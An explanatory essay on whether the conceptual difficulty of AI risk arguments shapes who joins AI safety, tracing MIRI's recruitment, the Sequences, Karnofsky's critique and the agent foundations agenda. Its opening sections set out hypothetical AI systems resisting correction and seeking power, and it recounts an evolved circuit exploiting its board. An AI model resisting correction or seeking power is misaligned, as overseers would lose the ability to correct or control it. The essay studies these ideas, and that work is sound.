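# Does the difficulty of AI risk arguments shape who works on AI safety?

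## What makes an argument hard, and how that could select people

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defends a wide definition that includes biased algorithms and privacy breaches, but notes that many people in the field talk about it mainly as a response to catastrophic risks from future systems. The history of that narrower concern includes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky helped found in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In those years, the case for joining him was a long chain of abstract reasoning about machines that nobody had built.

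A field's entry argument is the one newcomers meet first and must accept if it is to be their reason for joining. If the argument is hard, some kinds of people may be more likely to accept it than others. Social scientists call the result a selection effect, meaning a difference between a group and the wider population that comes from how its members joined. Such an effect might explain the backgrounds, temperaments and research interests of people in AI safety, but so might friendship, money or the technical demands of the jobs. People in the field also disagree about whether the argument is hard.

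### The classic argument

It has many versions. With the detail stripped out, it runs roughly as follows.

1. Engineers may build machines that outperform people at the kinds of thinking that confer power, such as science, planning and persuasion. The human brain is unlikely to be a ceiling. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern processor ticks about two billion times.
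2. High ability is compatible with almost any goal. A program built to lose at chess would get better at losing as it became more capable, and would not discover that it ought to win. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this claim the orthogonality thesis.
3. Most goals give a capable agent reason to stay switched on and to acquire money, computers and influence, because nearly everything is easier with them. This is instrumental convergence.
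4. Designers find it hard to specify the goal they intend, or to instil it. The score they use in training may reward the wrong thing. Or the machine may pick up a goal that matches the intended one in training and departs from it afterwards.
5. A mistake may be irreversible, since a capable machine with the wrong goal would work against attempts to correct it.

The neuron and chess program examples come from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a long report by Carlsmith, a philosopher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. For the last step, he draws a contrast with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but is not *trying* to spread.

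Carlsmith split the argument into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true. The first is that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build highly capable systems that plan and understand their strategic situation (65%). The second is that people will have strong incentives to build them (80%). The third is that it will be much harder to build systems that do not seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy (40%). The last three are that some deployed systems will seek power and cause enormous damage (65%), that this will grow until humanity is permanently disempowered (40%), and that this disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe (95%). Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

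Orthogonality is a full step in the classic version of the argument, but it appears only in a footnote in Carlsmith's report. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) maps his premises onto another list of claims, one of which is that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use. The argument therefore has no fixed number of steps, and how long it looks depends partly on who presents it.

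### Four kinds of difficulty

Length is the most obvious difficulty. A listener who loses one step may reach a different conclusion. The forum post *The best way so far to explain AI risk* attributes the low awareness of the risk to this problem. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, recalls that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and other early thinkers persuaded a fair number of people, including her. To her knowledge, they did so without any compelling and accessible account that took less than two hours to read. She takes this as a sign that persuasion is easier than people assume. The length also acted as a filter, because people had to be willing to read for at least two hours.

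The argument also assumes some knowledge of how AI systems are made. Engineers adjust an enormous number of connections in a modern system, little by little, until it performs well, and they do not know in detail how the result works. Grace guesses that many people think a programmer wrote the rules inside the system. Anyone who doesn't know how these systems are made will wonder, at the fourth step, why engineers don't simply write down the right goal.

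Yudkowsky called this problem inferential distance, which LessWrong, the discussion site that grew up around his writing, defines as the number of steps or concepts that one person must share with another before a point can get across. His 2007 essay *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* argues that people habitually underestimate this distance. The essay is part of a long series in which he tried to supply such steps himself. His example is a biologist who defends evolution as the simplest explanation. A physicist immediately sees why that matters, because physicists learn how often simple theories have succeeded in the history of science. Someone without that background may find the remark mildly interesting but wonder why the biologist treats it as decisive. The biologist went back one step in the argument but needed to go back two or more. Yudkowsky recommends starting from what the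 audience already accepts, and warns that a speaker who skips a step will seem crazy.

He traces the habit to life in bands of at most 200 people without writing, where everyone shared the same background and nobody had to explain what an oasis was. That story is speculation, but the useful part of the essay doesn't depend on it. Distance depends on the listener as well as the argument, so the same five steps can be close to what a decision theorist already knows and very far from what a nurse knows. If distance didn't vary between people in this way, difficulty would make the field smaller without changing its mix of people.

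A third difficulty is the lack of direct evidence. In 2021 Carlsmith was assessing systems that did not exist, and he admitted to a background sense that visions of the future "of this type" generally turn out wrong. This difficulty is smaller now. Harding and Kirk-Giannini can cite documented cases of misspecified rewards and misgeneralised goals in support of the fourth step. The first step is also easier for a newcomer to accept than it was in 2000, because the leading AI companies now say they want to build systems that can do anything a human can. MIRI's *The Problem*, a recent statement of the case, opens with this fact.

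Strangeness is a separate obstacle, since a person can follow every step of an argument and still recoil from the conclusion. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra, who compares academics' past wariness of the field to how people feel when someone tries to convert them to a religion. Explaining the argument more patiently does little to reduce that wariness, and seeing respected people take the argument seriously probably does more.

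If these difficulties select at all, they should not all select for the same people. Length should favour people who have spare time and enjoy long reasoning, and assumed knowledge should favour people with particular degrees. Thin evidence should put off experimental scientists more than philosophers. Strangeness should matter least to people who care little what their colleagues think, or whose friends already believe the argument. These are predictions, and some of the predicted effects work in opposite directions.

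### The view that the core worry is simple

The mathematician Andrew Critch, who once worked at MIRI, rejects the premise that the argument is hard to understand. "If things are smarter than us, they can outsmart us and cause us trouble," he wrote in a comment on Grace's essay, adding that talk of a substantial inferential gap had always seemed strange to him. Since about 2017 he had been telling his colleagues that Uber drivers, academics from other fields and strangers at parties understood the argument easily. Grace reports much the same from conversations with drivers, a make-up artist and her therapist. She weakly guesses that the immovable sceptics cluster in intellectual circles close to the AI risk community, the opposite of what one would expect if the argument were merely too hard for most people to follow.

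These are anecdotes from two people who were already deeply involved in the field, and most drivers listen politely to a passenger's theory. Still, the point about structure is a good one. Carlsmith himself puts the background worry in two claims that almost anyone can follow: intelligent agency is an extremely powerful force, and building agents much more intelligent than humans is playing with fire.

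The short version of the argument gets longer as the listener raises objections. People often support it by pointing out that the fate of chimpanzees now depends on a cleverer species. Carlsmith calls this suggestive but far from airtight, because chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice, and because humans, unlike the chimpanzees' ancestors, will have some control over what they create. Other listeners ask why the danger should arise in their lifetime, how software could hurt anyone, or why the builders would not just fix the fault. Answering each question requires a step that the short version left out. The people a research field wants to hire are likely to raise many objections, so they are likely to need the longer version.

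Critch's view and the older one can therefore both be right, because a single sentence may be enough to make someone uneasy, while persuading the same person to change careers may take several hours.

### Where selection can act

In a 1987 article on the Dutch peace movement, Klandermans and Oegema distinguished four reasons why people stayed away from a mass demonstration: they had no sympathy with the movement, nobody had tried to recruit them, they lacked the motivation, or something got in the way. They argued that each reason needs its own theory. Entering a field of work also has separate stages: hearing the argument, following it, accepting it, acting on it and getting a job.

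Conceptual difficulty directly affects whether people follow an argument and whether they accept it, but the effect need not always be in the same direction. The Communication Initiative describes a model of persuasion, later extended by the psychologist William McGuire, in which a trait such as intelligence can separately help or hinder attention, comprehension and acceptance. For example, the quickness that helps a listener follow a five-step argument may also help them spot a flaw in one of the steps.

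Other factors determine who gets through the remaining stages. Who hears the argument depends on the recruitment channel, such as a blog, course or friend. People who accept the argument may still not act on it. Klandermans (2015), in *Collective Action*, notes that even mass mobilisations rarely involve more than a few per cent of a population, although far more people share the grievance, and that social ties are crucial in turning readiness into action. Grace has met many people who were convinced by the argument but changed nothing in their lives as a result. A good number of those who took the risk seriously went on to build more capable AI.

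Some people also skip the middle stages. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's survey of the field shows that work on robustness, privacy or the monitoring of deployed models makes sense for ordinary reasons, and someone can do it for years without an opinion on instrumental convergence.

### A worked example

Suppose two groups of equal size hear an argument with six steps, as many as Carlsmith's has premises. Members of one group accept each step with probability 0.9, members of the other with probability 0.8. The shares who accept the whole argument are then

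0.9⁶ ≈ 53% and 0.8⁶ ≈ 26%,

a ratio of about 2. With two steps the shares are 81% and 64%, and the ratio falls to about 1.3. For *n* steps and acceptance rates *p* and *q* the ratio is (*p*/*q*)ⁿ, so a modest gap at each step compounds. Among those who accept, the first group makes up 67% after six steps and 56% after two.

The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, and both assumptions are probably false for real listeners. People may accept every step or none, depending on whether they trust the speaker. In the extreme case, where accepting one step means accepting them all, the shares stay at 90% and 80%, so a longer argument is no more selective than a short one.

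A single step could also account for the whole gap. Suppose both groups accept five of the steps with probability 0.9 each, but the first group accepts the sixth with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.45. The totals are then 53% and 27%, almost the same as before, but shortening the argument would narrow the gap only if it removed the sixth step. An observer who saw only the totals could not tell the two cases apart.

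Carlsmith's own case shows a further weakness in the model. He thought two of his six premises were more likely false than true. If people dropped out at the first premise they thought probably false, he would have dropped out at the third. Yet he called the overall risk disturbingly substantive and was working on it professionally. People can act on a small probability of a very large loss. An argument's length may still affect them, because, as Carlsmith warns, anyone reluctant to give a premise a very high probability will reach a lower overall probability with every premise added. He also warns that a compressed argument can hide how many things have to be true.

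### Rival explanations

Other forces could also easily outweigh a factor of two among those who accept the argument. If one group were ten times as likely to hear it, the difficulty of the steps would have little visible effect on who works in the field. Several such forces are plainly at work. Transformer, a publication whose main funder is also a large funder of AI safety, reports that the independent researcher Alex Altair finds it easy to consider applicants he knows for his team but has to vet strangers. The same article reports that the funder has spent more than $205 million on work related to transformative AI since January 2024, and that the field is concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. Pay also affects where people work. The average stipend for a computer science doctorate is roughly a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI.

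Being part of the AI safety community may itself change how people think. Carlsmith writes that the people he talks to most about AI risk are "heavily selected" for being concerned about it, and he expects their company to influence his thinking in ways he cannot fully correct.

| Rival explanation | What would point to it rather than to conceptual difficulty |
|---|---|
| Friendship networks | Among people who understand and accept the argument equally well, those with a friend in the field join far more often |
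| Funding | Entry rises and falls with grants while the argument stays the same |
| Pay | People who accept the argument decline posts over salary, and higher salaries bring in a different mix |
| Location | A new office or remote posts draw in people from elsewhere who had accepted the argument long before |
| Technical job requirements | Safety teams look like other machine learning teams, and the mix changes in posts that need no programming |
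| Effect of membership | Recruits resemble the wider population on arrival and grow alike afterwards |

If conceptual difficulty in particular affects who accepts the argument, the gap in acceptance between, say, philosophers and biologists should be wider for the long version than for the short one. An experiment could test this by giving each version to a random half of a mixed audience. Even a clear result would show only who follows and accepts the argument, since few experiments last long enough to record who takes a job in AI safety.

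Outside an experiment, it is hard to separate the effect of an argument's difficulty from other causes. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers with research mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. Money, jobs and publicity seem likelier causes than the five steps becoming easier to follow. But capable chatbots also reached the public in those years and made the first step far easier to believe, which lowered the argument's conceptual difficulty too. The effect of technical requirements is even harder to isolate, because a mathematics degree helps a person both to follow the argument and to pass the interview. The most informative cases would be people with the degree who joined without ever accepting the argument, and people who accepted it but could not get hired.

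## 2000 to 2012: teaching the prerequisites first

Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a chronology drawn largely from the institute's own pages. Yudkowsky used "Friendly" to mean that the machine's goals would stay good for people. Building one required only a handful of programmers.

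### A handful of programmers

By May 2004 the team had two confirmed members, including Yudkowsky. Tyler Emerson (2004), the institute's new executive director, appealed in its newsletter, *The SIAI Voice*, for "Singularitarians with software engineering and cognitive science expertise". Singularitarians believed that smarter-than-human intelligence was coming and wanted to work towards it, so Emerson was recruiting among people who had already accepted much of the case.

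He sent candidates to a page of "Team member requirements" by Yudkowsky, titled "So You Want To Be A Seed AI Programmer". (A seed AI is a program that can improve its own design.) LessWrong users recalled the page in late 2009, in the comments on *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*. One remembered that it warned for several pages that the best programmers on the planet might not be good enough, then said the team would probably work in Java, an everyday commercial language. Another remembered that anyone short of genius could donate or try for one of a few places for lesser programmers. A third was left feeling that "only the cool kids can play with us".

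Yudkowsky answered that he had written the page around 2002, that it needed updating, and that it described only the final programming team. He added that mentioning the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, would still help an applicant get his attention. He conceded that the people running the fellowships could work with a much wider range of colleagues than he could.

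The commenters were recalling a page several years old, and they had stayed in touch with the institute anyway. Anyone the page put off for good was not there to comment, so the thread probably understates its effect. But the effect had little to do with conceptual difficulty. Someone could understand and accept the whole argument and still conclude that the institute had no use for them. The organisers knew this was happening, and wrote in the 2009 call for fellows that "more than one brilliant, capable person" had not written to them because they doubted they were good enough. This kind of filter favours confident people, and it came from the decision to write the AI in-house with a tiny team.

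The audience was narrow before anyone judged an argument or a CV. Timelines records that Yudkowsky announced his early plans on mailing lists for transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome human limits. From February 2000 he also had his own list, SL4. Emerson told readers of the newsletter that the movement advanced "by word of mouth". Such lists had many programmers and presumably few nurses, so the institute would have ended up with programmers even if its argument had been simple.

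### Going back to the basics

In April 2003 Yudkowsky told the SL4 list that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers", and that he hoped to attract them by writing a book about rationality. In a 2011 interview with the mathematician John Baez, he said he had spent years looking for others to join him, which he likened to "beating my head against the wall", before he decided to start over and teach the basics first. He thought newcomers needed those basics to follow his more advanced arguments.

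He named three of these basics. Scope insensitivity is the tendency to care roughly as much about a disaster that threatens a million people as about one that threatens a thousand. The affect heuristic is the habit of judging how risky or worthwhile something is by how it feels. Marginal expected utility is the good that one more unit of money or effort can be expected to do. Unless people understood these basics, he said, saving the world through AI research could not compete for support with a charity for rare diseases in cute kittens.

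All three are prerequisites for caring about the cause, and in particular for preferring it to causes with more immediate appeal. None is about computers, and they would not help a listener see why a capable machine might resist being switched off, or why its designers might fail to give it the right goal. This part of the teaching probably selected for people who were willing to act on arithmetic even when it conflicted with their sympathies, whatever subject they had studied. Effective altruism later appealed to the same willingness.

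The argument about AI needed separate prerequisites, as Baez found when he asked Yudkowsky for it. Baez expected his readers to share Yudkowsky's wish for humanity to survive but to recoil from self-improving AI as the means. Yudkowsky replied with a thought experiment. If Gandhi were offered a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it because he does not want people to die. By the same reasoning, a machine able to rewrite itself would try to preserve its present goals. Yudkowsky expected Baez to want a formal version but could not supply one. The standard mathematics of rational choice broke down when an agent reasoned about changing the part of itself that did the reasoning. Another obstacle was Löb's theorem, a result in logic that stops any sufficiently strong, consistent formal system from proving that its own proofs can be trusted.

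A layperson can follow the Gandhi example, but a person needed mathematical logic to see why the rest was a research problem and to want to spend years on it. Different people would meet each set of prerequisites, and the institute wanted the few who met both.

Yudkowsky also told Baez that since he had started explaining the basics, the institute had been growing faster and "attracting more interesting people". He offered no figures, and the dates suggest other causes. In 2004 Emerson was looking for donors to match $10,000, which would pay Yudkowsky a subsistence salary. Timelines records that the investor Peter Thiel began matching donations up to $100,000 in December 2005. That was almost a year before the launch of Overcoming Bias, the blog where Yudkowsky wrote most of his lessons. The institute had also moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005. In May 2006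 it held its first Singularity Summit, at Stanford, and the Summit became an annual conference.

The claim about interesting people is harder to test, because Yudkowsky had spent years writing essays on how to think and was likely to find the people who enjoyed them interesting. The institute's own list of its achievements for 2009 offers some support. It describes LessWrong as "a key venue for SIAI recruitment" and adds that many visiting fellows had first discovered the institute there. This suggests the blog was important for recruitment, but not whether its lessons changed how readers thought or simply attracted people who already thought that way.

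### The Sequences, LessWrong and a Harry Potter novel

The lessons became known as the Sequences, several hundred posts that Yudkowsky finished in April 2009. He had launched LessWrong two months earlier, with the posts as its founding material. They cover biases in human judgement, the nature of evidence, reductionism (the view that large things are nothing more than their parts), quantum physics, and the foundations of ethics. Most of the material on AI comes in the second half.

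Yudkowsky's later posts linked to earlier ones that he expected readers to know, and those linked to others. One essay summarizing his view of ethics ran to more than 7,000 words. A critic on LessWrong estimated that reading everything would take him half a year, far longer than the two hours of reading that Grace remembers from the early days.

The Sequences also included conclusions that the argument about AI did not need. One long-time reader complained of having to accept several large philosophical conclusions at once, including the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs in some branch of reality. The classic argument does not depend on many worlds. A physicist who thought Yudkowsky was wrong about quantum mechanics might still have stopped reading there, and a reader who enjoyed bold positions would have had an extra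 reason to go on. Some users praised the posts as witty and easy to digest, while another called them amateurish and compared reading them to reading the Bible. Because the Sequences were so long, they may have selected partly for people who liked Yudkowsky's prose.

Many people on LessWrong had not done the reading. About 1,090 people answered the site's 2011 survey:

| How much of the Sequences respondents had read | Number | Share |
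|---|---|---|
| None, or a quick glance | 323 | 30% |
| About a quarter | 170 | 16% |
| About half | 169 | 16% |
| About three-quarters | 167 | 15% |
| Nearly all | 253 | 23% |

People who answer a website's voluntary survey tend to be its regulars, so the share of all visitors who had finished was probably lower. Even among the respondents, three in ten had joined the community with almost none of the supposed prerequisites. They may have come for the conversation, the psychology or the company.

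Reading the Sequences did not guarantee agreement about AI either. In the same survey, 16.5% of respondents chose unfriendly AI as the existential risk they feared most, while 38.5% had read at least three-quarters of the posts. Even if everyone who chose AI was among these heavy readers, 57% of the heavy readers would have put some other danger first. A defender of the Sequences pointed out that people could rank another risk higher and still think AI deserved attention, partly because a friendly AI could help against the other dangers. That is fair, but the figures still count against the idea that anyone who did all the reading would reach Yudkowsky's conclusion.

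In February 2010 he published the first chapter of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a serial novel whose hero applies scientific reasoning to magic. Readers didn't need an interest in AI or the patience for essays. The institute later asked nearly all the donors who had given it more than $3,000 in 2013 how they had first come across it, and Timelines reports that four named the novel. These four were donors rather than researchers, but their answers show that people could find the institute without first encountering the entry argument.

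### What the institute asked of its fellows

By 2009 the institute was also bringing people to California to live and work together. Fifteen LessWrong users spent that summer in a house in Santa Clara, and Anna Salamon, who ran the programme, then invited applications all year round. Her *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* required only that applicants be able to get things done, seriously aspire to rationality, and be passionate about reducing existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or its long-term future).

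Salamon then listed fourteen optional advantages, including "dazzling brilliance at math or philosophy", management experience, extraversion, marketing, web design, a legal background and a record of running large events. She also offered credit for any way an applicant differed from the typical LessWrong user and might notice what the others were missing. The organisers evidently thought they already had too many people who fit that type.

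The call was much less restrictive about skills than the search for seed AI programmers. But two of its three requirements concerned how applicants thought and what they cared about, which were attitudes the Sequences had set out to teach. One fellow, a software developer from Sweden, wrote that applicants did not have to agree with the institute's particular beliefs and that interest and motivation mattered most. That softens the requirement, but it seems unlikely that someone who rejected the argument that AI was an existential risk would be passionate about existential risk.

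When an eighteen-year-old who had left high school asked how to become useful, Salamon advised him to work on his rationality and people skills, and to learn mathematics, physics, programming or possibly analytic philosophy, "because they teach useful habits of thought". She recommended mathematics as preparation for thinking well about the cause, though it would later also help with getting a research job.

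The terms of the fellowship also affected who came. The institute paid only for flights, food and a bed. *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* (2010) offered stays of between a week and three months on similar terms, to readers who had "been interested in SIAI for a while". Students and people between jobs could accept this far more easily than parents with mortgages, and that alone would have kept the group young.

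The organisers may also have rewarded a narrower set of abilities than they advertised. In 2012 a commenter with inside knowledge of the programme described an internal points system for fellows. Fellows earned points for conference papers and for karma, the score that LessWrong users award each other's posts, but none for management or for improving the organisation. The only chores that counted were cleaning the house and giving people lifts. Another commenter remembered the programme as developing people for many roles, including management. If the account of the points is right, the fellows who did best were those whose writing pleased LessWrong's readers, although the call had asked for lawyers and event organisers.

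### A critic who had done the reading

Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors. In June 2010, he wrote on its blog that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject (GiveWell 2010). He thus accepted the general worry, as Critch says most people do, but he did not think the institute, the only organisation he was considering, was a good place to give money.

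By 2011, teaching the prerequisites had become a large part of the institute's work. When GiveWell (2011) asked the institute to list everything it was doing, it first listed a proposed panel of experts who would sort out the research on subjects such as diet, partly to show that there is a general skill of making sense of the world. It then listed two books on rationality that Yudkowsky was writing.

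In May 2012 Karnofsky published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* on LessWrong. He wrote that the institute's argument had seemed to him to skip important steps ever since he first heard it. For a long time he had blamed his own poor understanding, and the institute's supporters had dismissed objections like his as "layman's misunderstandings". After many long conversations and reading everything they recommended, he no longer believed that his understanding was the problem.

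Karnofsky raised three objections. The first was that an all-powerful machine with a "Friendly" goal would probably still end in disaster, even if a hundred of the best-qualified people had checked the design, because nobody could test the theory before everything depended on it. He put the probability of disaster above 90%. The second was that the institute had ignored the difference between an agent and a tool. Google Maps, for example, is a tool. It works out possible routes, scores them and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to take it. Karnofsky thought that a very capable AI could work the same way and would be much safer than one that acted on its own conclusions. The third was that the institute's scenario required many more specific things to be true than it first appeared to. Carlsmith gave a similar warning about compressed arguments nine years later.

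In the part of his post that a LessWrong user reprinted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*, Karnofsky says he had read the vast majority of the Sequences. He enjoyed them and disagreed with very little, but he says he would have disagreed with very little before reading them too. Reading them neither gave him background he had lacked nor brought him to agree with the institute. He is only one reader, and evaluating arguments for charities was his job, but teaching the prerequisites first should have worked on a reader like him.

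He also thought the institute was too selective, favoring people who shared its preconceptions when it decided whom to hire and whose criticism to take seriously. When others rejected its arguments, it tended to blame their rationality instead of improving the arguments. He suspected that it cared less about engaging critics than about people who were "naturally drawn to it". On this account, the early field was narrow less because the ideas were difficult than because of how the institute treated people who were not persuaded.

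Luke Muehlhauser, who had become executive director six months earlier, largely agreed, commenting that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct or mistaken in ways the institute had never clearly addressed in writing. Yudkowsky disputed the point about tools, arguing that a safer-sounding name does not make the underlying mathematics easier to get right. Muehlhauser's concession matters more for the question of difficulty, because if the institute had not written down its answers to obvious objections, better writing could have removed some of the difficulty newcomers faced.

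### "Have you read the Sequences?"

Other critics on LessWrong were simply told to read more first. In one exchange, a user who doubted the institute's claims admitted he had read perhaps thirty posts. He asked whether people without time to read hundreds were excluded from the discussion, and why the required reading was the Sequences rather than more technical work on AI. The user who had sent him to the Sequences replied that it is unfair for a believer to tell an atheist to read every theologian since Augustine before arguing, but that a neurosurgeon may reasonably ignore advice on technique from someone who has never opened a medical textbook. He said he was unsure which case this one resembled.

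Outsiders can check a neurosurgeon's results without understanding the surgery, because they can see whether patients recover. Karnofsky complained that the institute had nothing comparable. It had few impressive endorsements and no achievements that an outsider could recognise, and it had passed up chances to test itself. Without such a check, telling critics to read more works equally well as a defence of good and bad arguments. The doubter noted that the hundreds of AI researchers he had written to could likewise have told the institute's supporters to come back when they knew more about AI.

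The demand also makes agreement look more common than it is. Suppose 100 sympathetic people and 100 doubters start the Sequences, and 50 of the sympathetic people finish but only 10 of the doubters do. Five out of six finishers will then be sympathetic, even if no post has changed anyone's mind. A community that listens mainly to finishers will hear little disagreement and may conclude that the argument convinces everyone who understands it.

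Some readers did change their minds. The user who made the neurosurgeon comparison had once thought unfriendly AI was just another crazy idea about the future, and he credited the Sequences with converting him. But when he looked through the list of posts for the ones that had convinced him, he found none that argued directly for the conclusion. He thought his worldview might have changed gradually, or he might have noticed that the author was very clever and believed the conclusion. If the second explanation is right, the hundreds of posts on prerequisites persuaded him mainly by leading him to trust their author.

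In 2012 the institute was considering finding exceptional mathematicians first and teaching them about rationality and AI risk afterwards, because a Friendly AI team would have to create a great deal of new mathematics. *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, part of a series on ways to reduce AI risk, describes the ideal recruits as trustworthy, altruistic and highly capable. Very few people might have all three qualities.

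## 2013 to 2020: one entrance through logic, another through machine learning

The institute took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013 and began to act on its plan to find exceptional mathematicians. For the next few years, people could start working on the dangers of advanced AI by learning logic and decision theory and impressing MIRI. From about 2016, they could also enter the field through machine learning (the branch of computing in which programs learn from data) and the new safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. MIRI and these teams both worried about machines pursuing goals nobody intended, but they expected newcomers to know very different things.

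### An agenda built on theory

MIRI's research in these years was mostly agent foundations, which uses logic, probability and decision theory to study how an ideal reasoning agent would behave. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) covers the classic argument in a few paragraphs. The rest is about how to build an agent that reliably pursues whatever goals it has, how to give it good ones, and how to ensure that it lets its programmers correct their mistakes.

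Soares and Fallenstein did not think testing would be enough. In one experiment, a search program modelled on evolution had to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. It used the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. It could not have found that trick on a simulated board that included only the features that seemed relevant. Soares and Fallenstein expected a smarter system to find stranger tricks, so they wanted to understand precisely what problem it would be solving before anyone built it.

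MIRI hoped to do for intelligence in general what the mathematician Claude Shannon had done for chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Shannon described ideal play as a search through a tree of moves and replies. The full tree is far too large to search, but programmers can approximate the search.

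Soares and Fallenstein also restricted the agenda to topics that few people were studying. They considered program verification, the use of proof to check that software meets its specification, crucial, but left it out because it already had a lively research community. This made sense as a way to divide up the work, but a neglected topic has no supply of graduates, so MIRI had to find people who would train themselves.

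### Why a system that reasons by proof cannot trust its successor

One problem on the agenda is the Löbian obstacle, which Yudkowsky had mentioned to Baez in 2011. It concerns a program that acts only when it can prove, from a fixed set of axioms, that the action is safe. The program is about to build a smarter successor that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms. It cannot check all the successor's future actions in advance, because if it could predict them all, the successor would not be smarter. It therefore needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe.

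Since the successor uses the program's own axioms, the program would have to prove that whatever its axioms prove is true. Take the false statement 0 = 1. "If my axioms prove that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" is another way of claiming that the axioms never prove that 0 = 1, or in other words that they are consistent. The logician Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem extends this to every statement. Write □P for "the axioms prove P". Then

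if the axioms prove □P → P, they already prove P.

So the program can prove that the successor is right to conclude an action is safe only if the program's own axioms already prove the action safe, which means it is back to checking actions one by one. It could instead give the successor weaker axioms, which it can prove sound, but that successor would have to do the same with its own successor, and each generation would be able to prove less than the one before.

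Soares and Fallenstein wrote that many of the same difficulties reappear in early attempts to combine logic with probability. They expected real systems to weigh probabilities rather than prove theorems, so without this finding the obstacle might look like an artefact of a toy model. Anyone who wanted to help overcome these difficulties needed a good knowledge of formal logic, which hardly any machine learning job requires.

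### The reading list

In *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, Soares told students who hoped to become MIRI researchers what to learn. He began with set theory because most of modern mathematics, including the other textbooks and papers he recommended, relies on it. Computability and logic came next because they establish what machines can and cannot do. He then listed probability, statistics, machine learning and a general grounding in AI. After these basics, he recommended separate reading for each topic on the 2014 agenda.

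| Topic on the agenda | The question in plain terms | What Soares told newcomers to study |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic world-models | How can a program learn about a universe that contains the program? | Solomonoff's theory of ideal prediction, and AIXI, an idealised agent based on it |
| Decision theory | Which action is best, if the program could only ever have taken one? | Decision theory, game theory and the logic of provability |
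| Logical uncertainty | How sure should a reasoner be of something it has not had time to work out? | More probability theory, then papers that assign probabilities to logical sentences |
| Vingean reflection | How can a system trust a smarter successor? | First-order logic |
| Corrigibility | How can a system be built so that it accepts correction? | A paper or two, because the topic was new |
| Value learning | How can a system learn what people want? | Papers on learning values and on moral uncertainty |

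The question about decision theory arises, for example, when a program plays against an exact copy of itself and each can cooperate or betray the other. Betrayal scores slightly higher whatever the other player does, so a program using standard causal reasoning, which treats the copy's move as fixed, will betray. But the copy will do the same, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Working out what the program should have done requires knowing what would have happened if a fixed piece of code had produced a different output, and no existing theory offered a satisfactory way to determine that. The logic of provability is on the list because researchers had shown that programs able to read each other's code could cooperate safely based on what they proved about each other.

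Soares advised readers of the list to skip what they already knew and drop any topic that bored them. Malo Bourgon of MIRI told an interviewer that nobody needed to understand the entire guide before starting or to have a long academic career.

Soares wrote the guide for people who were "already on board with MIRI's mission". He left the case for the research's urgency to the last part, where he recommended Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and the collected Sequences. The guide covered mathematics because the work required it, not to help readers accept the argument about AI. If that requirement filled MIRI with people who liked logic, the difficulty of the argument was at most an indirect cause, though it probably was one. Logic was on the reading list because MIRI insisted on so much theory before testing anything, and only people who expected the first serious mistake to be irreversible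 would insist on that.

### Seven textbooks

Soares had taken this route himself. He was a programmer when he started on the textbooks MIRI then recommended. He opened seven, finished five, and contributed to a research result within 18 weeks. The following year he was the first author of the agenda, and he then wrote the guide. A colleague who joined in 2015 believed that Soares had learned much of his mathematics from the books on the list.

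His case shows that a newcomer did not need a mathematics degree if they could finish a textbook roughly every three and a half weeks. That requirement is also very selective, favouring people with free evenings, a talent for mathematics and enough conviction to study for months without any promise of a job. Nobody counted the people who gave up during the first textbook. Soares was already convinced that the work mattered, so the difficulty he overcame was in the mathematics.

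### Workshops, and an applicant who passed the tests

Studying alone was rarely enough to join MIRI. Soares said people usually joined by attending a MIRI workshop and getting to know the staff, or by solving an open problem and posting the result on the research forum. Bourgon said a workshop was usually essential. MIRI paid all expenses, including international flights. A promising visitor might then do some contract work before anyone discussed a permanent post. This let MIRI judge people over months, which helped it choose colleagues but probably favoured those who got on with existing staff.

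In 2017 MIRI began looking for a different kind of recruit. According to the *MIRI 2017 fundraiser and strategy update*, it wanted to try out some of its ideas in software and was interested in hiring exceptional engineers. Nate Soares (2018) wrote in *2018 update: our new research directions* that MIRI had previously known how to speed up its research only with a "relatively atypical" breed of mathematician, but could now use good programmers. He said they did not need a doctorate, research experience, a background in machine learning, freakishly high test scores or "a halo of destiny". These requirements were much less demanding than those on Yudkowsky's 2002 page.

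The remaining requirements were about taste. Soares warned that people who weren't excited by MIRI's earlier work in logic and decision theory would probably not enjoy the new work either. Many of the staff had a background in physics, and the programmers tended to like formal logic, probability or type theory, a branch of mathematics close to programming. MIRI had also decided to keep most new results secret, which Soares admitted would make it harder to attract and assess researchers.

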